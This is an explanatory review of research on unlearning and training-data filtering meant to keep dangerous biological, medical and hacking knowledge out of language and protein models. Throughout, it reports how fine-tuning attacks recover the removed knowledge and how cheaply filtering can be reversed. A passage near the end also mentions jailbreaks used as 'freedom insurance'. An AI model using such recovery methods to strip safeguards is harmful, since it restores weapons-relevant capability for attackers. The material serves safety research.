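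Real developers don't have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied an unlearned model instead. The new network learns from the old one's outputs, and if those never show the unwanted skill, most of it isn't passed on. Copying made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for a model trained on filtered data. The copy can only be as good as the model it learns from. In the arithmetic experiment, copying helped less after RMU, which had blocked the unwanted skill less completely than another method and had done more damage to addition and subtraction.

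Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model stops showing the unwanted capability.
2. Make a copy and damage all its weights by shrinking them and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs until it works properly again.

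The formula for the damage is

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where θ stands for the weights and N for random noise. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, which leaves the weights alone, to 1, which erases them. The scale β controls the amount of noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 that drew a noise value of 0.2 would become 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. The noise mattered less than the shrinking, and for most values of α the choice of β made little difference.

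Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but the damage took more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training text, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. When Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on WMDP, using an existing model with 2 billion weights, it again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU on average. Several rival methods offered a similar balance of resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attributed this to too little repair, because they had retrained the damaged copy on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original model had learned from. A large developer could afford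 much more retraining, and many already distil their big models into cheaper ones, so they could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost. But nobody has yet shown that UNDO works as well on dangerous knowledge in a large model as it did on Korean.

### Choosing which directions to change

Some methods from 2026 improve a model's behavior immediately after unlearning. The one in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) scored lower than RMU on the dangerous questions and slightly higher on MMLU. Other research focuses on making the change last, and two closely related methods do this by avoiding the directions that relearning most easily reverses.

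Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found that earlier unlearning methods changed a model's weights in much the same directions as an attacker's fine-tuning. About 34 percent of the attacker's change, within the part they analysed, fell in the 50 most prominent directions, compared with 33 to 41 percent for the earlier methods. The model also relies heavily on these directions for harmless text, so changes to them damage the model and are easy to reverse. RepSelect calculates the weight change that would make the unwanted text less likely, shrinks its most prominent components, and applies what remains. Only about 6 percent of its change fell in the 50 most prominent directions.

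Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of unwanted material, including facts about biology and a tendency to flatter users. After relearning, the probability of the unwanted answers was still lower than in the original model, and the reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best older method. MMLU scores stayed within 1 or 2 percent of the original. The ratios are large partly because the older methods achieved so little when every method was allowed to disrupt the model's handling of ordinary text only very slightly. Within that limit, RMU and NPO hardly reduced the biology knowledge even before relearning.

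RepSelect was also tested against an attacker who knew how it works and designed the fine-tuning to exploit it. This attacker recovered less of the removed knowledge than one who used ordinary fine-tuning. In this test, then, the protection did not depend on keeping the method secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. But the test covered only two models and two kinds of material, and the same people designed both the attack and the defence.

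Xiao and colleagues likewise moved unlearning away from the dominant directions. Their technique hardly helped when added to RMU alone, but it did much better when combined with an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that filters the weight changes. The score on computer-security questions then fell from 57.6 to 25.9 percent and rose to only 31.6 percent after relearning, while MMLU stayed within half a point of the original. Without Xiao and colleagues' technique, the score after relearning was 37.2 percent, so the earlier technique accounted for much of the improvement.

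### When is unlearning removal?

Lee and colleagues measure removal on a scale that places an unlearned model between mere suppression and a model that never learned the material. If P is a model's score on the unwanted capability after relearning, the fraction removed is

(P_new − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

Suppose that, after the same further training, a model with ordinary unlearning scores 55 percent and one trained on filtered data scores 35 percent. A new method that scores 40 percent gets (40 − 55) / (35 − 55), or 0.75, which means it has closed three quarters of the gap.

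Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU score close to zero on this scale in most tests, so they are better understood as adding another behavioural layer. RMU's layer lies deeper than a refusal and may be much harder to bypass for an attacker who can only send requests. On current evidence, circuit breaking appears to be a behavioural layer too. Such a layer can be worthwhile on a hosted model if the developer doesn't let customers fine-tune it. On an open-weight model, it lasts only until someone trains the model further, perhaps for a harmless reason.

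RepSelect and the best of Xiao and colleagues' combinations are harder to classify. They make the knowledge considerably harder to recover, but the researchers compared them with other unlearning methods, not with a model that had never learned the material. A score of 31.6 percent after relearning might be what such a model would get, or a more persistent attacker might recover the rest.

UNDO and full distillation have the best claim to removing dangerous knowledge, because in small models they came close to 1. Both destroy some or all of the old weights, then retrain the model to recover its useful abilities. This strongest form of unlearning takes 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed to retrain from scratch without the dangerous material, so it doesn't save much.

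## Can a model be built without the knowledge in the first place?

If removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model takes nearly as much compute as retraining it, a developer might do better to filter the training data so that the model never learns that knowledge. The filter has to find the dangerous material among hundreds of millions of documents without discarding too much else. For an open-weight model, the value of filtering also depends on how easily someone could later teach the model the missing material.

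### Leaving out the biology papers

*Deep Ignorance* remains the most detailed public test of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained a series of language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered the text.

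The filter had two stages. For the first, the researchers used an AI model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subjects that WMDP's biology questions cover, then discarded terms that were too common elsewhere, leaving 6,178. Any document containing at least two of these terms went to the second stage, where a small language model trained as a classifier assessed whether the document was really about the unwanted subjects. Nearly 92 percent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took little computation. Even the most computationally demanding combination of filters added only 0.83 percent to the computation required for training.

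The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword list flagged. That was 8.42 percent of the documents used in pretraining, and slightly more of the higher-quality text used near the end. Many of those documents must have been harmless. In one test, the list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share would probably be lower on ordinary web pages, where relevant documents are much rarer.

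To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues dropped about a third of WMDP's biology questions, because three other models could pick the right answers without seeing the questions. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent and the strongly filtered one 35.4 percent. In a harder format, the researchers gave each model only the question and checked which of the four options it gave the highest probability. The unfiltered model then scored 36.3 percent and the filtered one 24.4 percent, which is no better than guessing. The filtered model probably got its extra points in the first format from clues in the options.

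Filtering did not consistently harm the model's other abilities. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1 percent, the strongly filtered one averaged 55.5 percent, and the versions that used the classifier scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. One would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that the filtered models never had.

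O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a filtered model false biology, using scientific papers that another AI model had rewritten with errors. They had expected this to make the truth harder to learn, but it often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the rewritten papers made the model familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering training data probably won't work equally well against every kind of harm. It seems to suit precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. But earlier attempts to filter out abusive text sometimes produced models that were easier to push into bad behaviour.

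### Dropping words instead of documents

If an article about growing vegetables contains one sentence about food poisoning, a document filter must either keep or remove the whole article. Keeping it can be a mistake because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the closely related field of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show much dangerous ability.

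To find the medical words, they first used a sparse autoencoder on a sample of text. This tool separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They picked out the medical features and labelled the words that strongly activated them. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole training text. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each word, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In the more thorough version, the researchers replaced each medical word with a blank placeholder. In the other, the model could read the medical words but didn't learn to predict them.

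Most of the results are in terms of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions have a lower loss. Rathi and Radford converted the loss on medical text into a computing slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

The slowdown is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, it was more than 7,000 with placeholders and about 30 with document filtering. A slowdown of 7,000 means that a filtered model trained for 7,000 hours would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained for one hour.

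The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably less precise than the smaller figure, because it appears to extend the trend for unfiltered models beyond the ones they trained. Their smallest model used roughly a 900th of the computing of the largest. But other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost little or nothing in other sciences and the humanities, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. One filtered model, when asked about bone cysts, described them as a type of bacteria.

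An attacker who has the weights can restore the knowledge more easily than the 7,000-fold slowdown suggests, because he doesn't need to repeat the pretraining. He can take a model already trained on English and some biology and fine-tune it only on medicine. When Rathi and Radford did this with their largest models, the one trained with placeholders needed about 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU to match the unfiltered model's loss. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. By this measure, filtering tokens was about nine times as effective as filtering documents, compared with more than 200 times as effective by the slowdown figures.

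One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. It seems to have learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer probably couldn't train them to answer questions about one branch and refuse those about another.

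### Steering a subject into weights that can be deleted

Every filter depends on labels, which are never perfect. Some evidence suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow. If so, a filter that misses one bad document in a thousand will become less adequate with larger training sets, because the same error rate lets more bad documents through.

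Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make training more tolerant of such errors with selective gradient masking, or SGTM. The developer keeps the unwanted text but reserves a small part of the network for it, then deletes that part after training. In their main experiment, the reserved part of each layer was one of its 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of its 4,096 neurons. The treatment of a passage depends on its label:

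- If the label confidently marks the passage as unwanted, the model reads it with the whole network, but only the reserved weights change.
- If the label confidently marks it as harmless, the model reads it with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to work without them.
- If the passage has no confident label, all the weights can change as usual.

The method differs most from filtering in the third case. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled passages on that subject mostly change those weights too. The researchers tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, although the unlabelled text contained 144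 million. The leakage into the rest of the network was therefore equivalent to less than 1 percent of that text. It was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this experiment had only 64 million weights.

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then fine-tuned the models until their loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to reach that loss, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU.

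Plain filtering did about as well, however. A model needed 85 million tokens when only biology articles were filtered out of its training data, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and earth science were filtered out too. SGTM's advantage is that it keeps more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter while removing at least as much biology. But training takes about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability. The developer can also keep a copy of the model from before the deletion.

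### Pushing against a subject during pretraining

A developer could filter out unwanted documents and also use them to train the model to predict such text badly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medicine in *DETER*, a paper from the Swiss university EPFL. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and pretrained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5 percent.

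Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps seems to have kept the damage small. Training programs keep a running record of recent changes to the weights and use it to choose the next one. When both kinds of training shared one record, the model appeared far worse at medicine, but almost all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and its biology performance fell much more. Keeping separate records avoided most of the damage to biology without weakening the protection.

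The next table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models they had already filtered.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
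| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. Its general loss was about the same as the unfiltered model's, but it did somewhat worse than the filtered model on biology questions. The growth with size is encouraging but tentative, because the researchers trained each model only once and changed some settings for the largest.

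They also point out that these amounts are small in absolute terms. Every model in the comparison caught up with the unfiltered one, and DETER needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of its pretraining text.

### Eighty dollars of computing

Filtering looks less promising in a study of biological models. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The models are small, and their developers usually publish the weights. Some developers have left out viral data because a model trained on it might help someone design a dangerous virus.

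Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models from scratch with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 percent of the data.

The filtering worked, and it worked better on larger models. Between the smallest and the largest size, unfiltered models improved considerably at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins improved 99 percent as much on non-viral proteins but only 36 percent as much on viral ones. Most of the shortfall on viral proteins came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and filtering caused almost no loss at this task for several other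 families.

The filtering was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The most expensive to restore, the model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79 to rent. Smaller models cost much less, and the two smallest had already caught up when the researchers first checked. Because the cost rose with size, the researchers think it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

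They also estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They get this figure by taking the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues reported for four fine-tuning runs and working out the price of one, which is about $50. A separate calculation supports that price. Training takes roughly

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

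arithmetic operations. For 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens, this comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. At the chip speed and rental price that Maiwald and colleagues use for their own models, that much arithmetic costs a little over $40.

However, this is the cost of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which isn't known to have succeeded. Maiwald and colleagues write as if 305 million tokens were enough to recover the lost performance. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models resisted fine-tuning up to that limit, and doesn't state any point at which they caught up with the unfiltered model. Recovery may therefore cost more. The computing for a run ten times as long would still cost only about $400, but the longest attack already went through its collection of papers twice, so a longer run would have to repeat them many more times or use new ones.

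### Why the recovery costs differ so much

The published figures in the table below range from 2 million to about a billion tokens. The last column uses the formula and prices above, except for the protein models, where it gives the researchers' own cost figures.

| Study | Subject and model size | Finishing line | Further training | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi (DETER) | Medicine, 1.03 billion weights | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | About 4 cents |
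| Shilov and colleagues (SGTM) | Biology, 254 million weights | Ordinary model's loss on Wikipedia biology | 92 million tokens of biology, plus as much other text | About $1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues (filtering) | Biology related to weapons, 6.9 billion weights | None stated, as testing stopped at a fixed length | 305 million tokens, without a stated recovery | About $40 for the longest run |
| Maiwald and colleagues (filtering) | Viral proteins, 3 billion weights | Unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |

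Model size explains some of the differences in how much compute it takes to undo the protections, because a larger model needs more compute to process each token. It can't explain why the number of tokens varies so much. Undoing plain document filtering took 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, about 700 times the 0.12 million it took in the DETER experiments, although the models were nearly the same size (254 and 224 million weights).

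The most likely explanation is that the two studies set different standards for recovery. Shilov and colleagues compared their models with one trained on all of Wikipedia's biology, about 137 million tokens, and tested both on more articles of the same kind. To match it, a filtered model had to make up for most of that training. In the DETER experiments, the unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, but the test used research papers from PubMed, a biomedical database. The attacker then trained the filtered model on PubMed papers, the same kind of text as the test, which the unfiltered model had probably seen much less of. A hundred thousand tokens is a few dozen papers at most, which is too little to learn medicine from, so the model probably gained mainly by learning how such papers are written.

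Loss also differs from a test of facts because it averages over every word, including the many that a model can predict from grammar or style alone. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if one knows fewer facts. In the DETER experiments, the models kept training well past the point where their loss matched the unfiltered model's. At the end, the DETER models still did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone, although by then models with token filtering did about as badly. O'Brien and colleagues instead measured answers to questions, which comes closer to what an attacker wants. But a test score can stay near chance while a model slowly learns, and then rise quickly.

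Recovery also depends on the subject. A protein model mostly needs to learn the patterns of a virus family, which it can learn from other proteins in the family. WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts, and further training can't supply a fact that is missing from both the original text and the attacker's. The effect of model size also seems to depend on the subject or the type of model. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining text to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share.

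Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers. They consistently show that filtered models take longer to recover than unlearned ones, but the gap ranges from 1.5 times to more than ten times. None of the experiments gives a good estimate of what it would take to restore real weapons knowledge to a large modern model.

### What an attacker still needs

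O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, and withheld only the dangerous documents they had filtered out. An attacker who has the code and models must still teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes computing power, skill and data.

Computing is the least scarce of these. If 305 million tokens were enough to restore the knowledge in a model with 100 billion weights, the computing would cost about $600, by the same calculation as before. A larger model might need more text, but the cost would have to be much higher to deter a determined group.

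Skill is a somewhat greater obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has everything needed to run thousands. Judging whether the training has worked may be harder. The researchers in these experiments had an unfiltered model to compare with each filtered one, and questions with known answers. An attacker usually has neither, and a novice couldn't easily tell a correct answer about a pathogen from a plausible mistake.

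Data could be the scarcest resource, depending on the subject. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding them out of their estimate. Their models didn't learn much about a missing virus family from the other families, which suggests that restricting the data could be effective. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues think that high-quality text may become the main bottleneck. They estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts, and that material more dangerous than WMDP's would be even harder to collect. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how good the text has to be, so an attacker might manage with a rough collection of public papers.

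However hard it is to restore the filtered knowledge, only one person has to do it, because a restored model is as easy to share as one without refusals. But people who remove refusals out of annoyance also unlock whatever dangerous knowledge the model has, while hardly anyone would collect training documents on biological weapons for the same reason. Filtering may therefore protect an open-weight model mainly by ensuring that nobody restores the dangerous knowledge by accident or for fun. It does much less against a group with its own experts and documents, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt.

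### What developers say they filter

Several large developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had said by 2025 that they filtered harmful content out of their pretraining text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them explained precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they checked the result. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company's filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or just removes pornography and spam.

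Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. These exclusions are easier to define than a text filter because databases already record which organism each sequence comes from.

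A developer's filter may leave dangerous knowledge in the training text. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate documents, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the training text. It doesn't mention any filter for biological, chemical or cybersecurity knowledge, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. Reflection relies largely on later training to protect against misuse. After that training, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests in Reflection's own tests.

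Reflection considers the release acceptable partly because it judges that Beam adds little to the risk from comparable open-weight models. Any developer can make this argument as long as its competitors don't filter. A developer that does filter bears the cost, while attackers can choose another model. Filtering the training data for a model like Beam would also be a much bigger job than the published experiments. Beam has more than 70 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, more than 40 times as much text.

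## What does removal cost, and what can it not reach?

Filtering training data only controls what a model learns in training. A filtered model can still answer questions about the missing material if a user includes the relevant text in the prompt.

### With the answer on the page

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers on the subjects their filter targeted. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract as well.

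Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book test. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, made models much worse at answering even when they were given the abstract. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open book. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning alone undoes circuit breaking.

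O'Brien and colleagues reply that a search tool adds little danger, because a person could use the same tool without the model. Their test is consistent with this, since its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can answer questions about a text it is given, but not that the model makes anyone more dangerous.

The reply is weaker if the attacker hasn't found the right page or can't understand it. If the useful facts are scattered across 2,000 papers and each takes 15 minutes to skim, a person would need 500 hours. A model with a search tool might finish in an afternoon, and it could also explain the jargon. The open-book test doesn't measure that kind of help.

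Other ways of keeping knowledge out of a model probably have the same weakness. Shilov and colleagues expect it in their method, which confines knowledge of a subject to certain weights, which the developer then deletes. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering will also work less well on protein models that look up related sequences while making a prediction, but they didn't test any such models.

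### Working out what was never taught

A strong enough model might gain dangerous abilities even after the text that teaches them is removed from its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether such abilities can emerge from training text that a filter has approved. It cites research in which models inferred general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from a few documents the filter missed, or from a few examples found with a search tool.

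As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that gives a filtered model with strong reasoning a search tool and measures how much of the missing knowledge it regains. Two results from this year are indirectly relevant.

One example comes from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes language models trained only on text from before 1931, decades before Python existed. The main model has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens, according to Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*. The researchers gave these "vintage" models a Python test, and the models solved some of the problems when given a few example functions in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. In one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and a model wrote the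 decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

In the other result, Maiwald and colleagues took a protein model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it using only laboratory measurements of non-viral ones. Its score for ranking the effects of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. That closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model before its own fine-tuning, but only 33 percent on a separate set of tests. Harmless data can evidently make up for some of what a filter removes, but the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed well ahead.

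How much a model can work out presumably depends on the kind of knowledge. It can deduce a decoder from the encoder, but it can at best make a good guess at the effect of a particular mutation on a particular virus, which somebody had to measure. A search tool would let it find the measurement if that is public. If a strong model has such a tool, filtering would therefore mainly protect information that is both hard to deduce and hard to find.

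On a hosted model, filtering could still help the developer notice misuse. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, giving the filters that monitor it much more text to examine.

### Facts and skills

Some harms don't depend on knowledge that a filter can isolate. The researchers whose filters for abusive text backfired suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies only to propensities, which require no precise knowledge, such as being insulting or complying with a harmful request.

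Some weapons knowledge consists of precise facts, but fraud and persuasion mostly depend on general skill. A model that can write a polite reminder from a bank can also write a fake one. To prevent a model from learning to persuade people, a developer would have to discard advertisements, speeches, job applications and many novels, and few people would want the resulting assistant. Filtering out descriptions of known scams might remove a few tricks but leave the skill intact.

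Hacking involves both facts and skills. A filter could remove facts, such as which version of a program has a certain flaw, but the people who repair the program need those facts too. Finding a new flaw takes skill at reading code, which is much of what programmers want from a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as unresolved whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

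The same survey concludes that filtering has worked for entire fields of science but not for some narrower scientific topics. It also cites a 2025 OpenAI study that found one kind of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model.

### Twenty missed, 1,250 lost

Even when the goal is to remove facts, a filter misses some relevant documents and flags some irrelevant ones. In the harder test in *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant.

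With those figures, if a collection contained 1,000 dangerous documents, the list would catch 980 and miss 20. It would flag about 2,230 documents in total (980 / 0.44), so the developer would also lose about 1,250 harmless ones.

The loss would probably be greater on ordinary web text. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous documents are scattered among 200,000, and the list flags 8.42 percent of the total, as it did in pretraining, or 16,840 documents. If 980 of those were dangerous, the developer would lose nearly 15,900 harmless documents, or about 16 for each dangerous one. In the real experiment, the list discarded roughly 35 million of about 410 million training documents.

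A developer can keep most of these by using a more lenient filter. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on data filtered this way, discarding a flagged document only if a classifier scored it above 0.5. This filter removed just 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, but it presumably missed more of the dangerous ones.

Missing even a few documents can make filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford simulated worse classifiers by randomly flipping some of their labels. When most labels were right, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once there were already many. Shilov and colleagues found something similar when they tried to keep Spanish out of a model. Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as a little Spanish got past the filter.

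One remedy for a poor classifier is to discard far more text. Rathi and Radford found that this can work if the model is large enough to learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But their models became worse at everything else as they discarded more.

### What legitimate users lose

The keyword list gives some idea of who the errors affect. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms, which includes "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics". The strong filter needed only two terms to remove a document from the training text, so it could have removed a leaflet about which inactivated vaccines are suitable for patients on immunosuppressive therapies.

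O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't show. Tests on neighbouring subjects are more likely to reveal them. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia with only the biology articles removed, it got worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and earth science. It got slightly better at history, geography and culture, because those subjects made up more of its training.

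In virology, a filter can weaken a model on the wrong viruses. Maiwald and colleagues, who measured the loss mostly on retroviruses, found it concentrated among viruses that infect humans but are not on their list of pathogens of concern. For the family that includes influenza, which is on the list, the model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as before. In this case, the filter hindered HIV researchers more than it would have hindered someone trying to misuse influenza.

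Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call this the dual-use dilemma. The knowledge needed to make vaccines, for example, overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons. A developer who withholds the ability from everyone gives up its benefits along with its risks, so several of these research teams suggest giving trusted users a fuller version of the model.

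Researchers could try to teach a filtered model the missing subject after pretraining, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that this may work less well than including it from the start. An unfiltered model may therefore remain more useful to a medical researcher, even though an attacker could restore part of the filtered model's missing knowledge with little effort.

### Can a model refuse what it doesn't understand?

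A model that lacks knowledge may still answer. When Rathi and Radford asked about dry lips, one of their models trained without medical text replied that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer would rather have such a model decline the question, and their refusal experiment, described in the previous section, suggests that it can learn to do so more reliably than an unfiltered one. But this advantage depended on replacing the medical words with placeholders. A model that received those words as input during training, but wasn't trained to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

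Models trained on less abusive language, however, are worse at identifying it. Rathi and Radford attribute this to recognising unfamiliar words being easier than judging whether a message is harmful. An abusive message mostly uses ordinary words, while a question about a disease contains words that were rare in the filtered model's training data. They also trained simple probes to identify medical words from a model's internal activity. The probes did almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

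A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar may refuse harmless questions about unfamiliar subjects, such as a new field of research. The experiment wouldn't reveal this, because its harmless questions were everyday requests. The researchers also didn't test whether the model would still refuse if the user supplied a passage explaining the unfamiliar words, as in the open-book test.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

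Filters can remove too much by mistake, but a government or company could also remove information on purpose. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for controlling what a model says work equally well whatever the controller wants to suppress. They count a use as misuse if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

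Their main evidence comes from China. They cite press reports that Chinese AI companies use keyword lists to filter politically unwelcome material out of training data, and that the Communist Party's official newspaper has been building a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. The regulator reportedly also requires each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that its model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The effects can spread abroad because developers elsewhere train on censored Chinese text. Several studies have found that Western models withhold information when people question them in simplified Chinese.

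A government can censor without these methods by banning foreign models, as China has. But a ban leaves people without a chatbot, while a filtered model gives them a useful product with parts of history missing. Some may argue that courts and constitutions protect people in democracies. Ball and Hackemann answer that many countries lack such laws, and that in the United States the right to free speech may even protect a company that slants its own model.

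Some people would go further and stop research on these methods. They argue that adults should be free to ask for what they like, and that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", much like the virtual private networks people use to get round internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann reject this because models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists and could harm vulnerable users. Instead, they call for more openness about how developers train their models, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that no single developer or state controls what people can learn.

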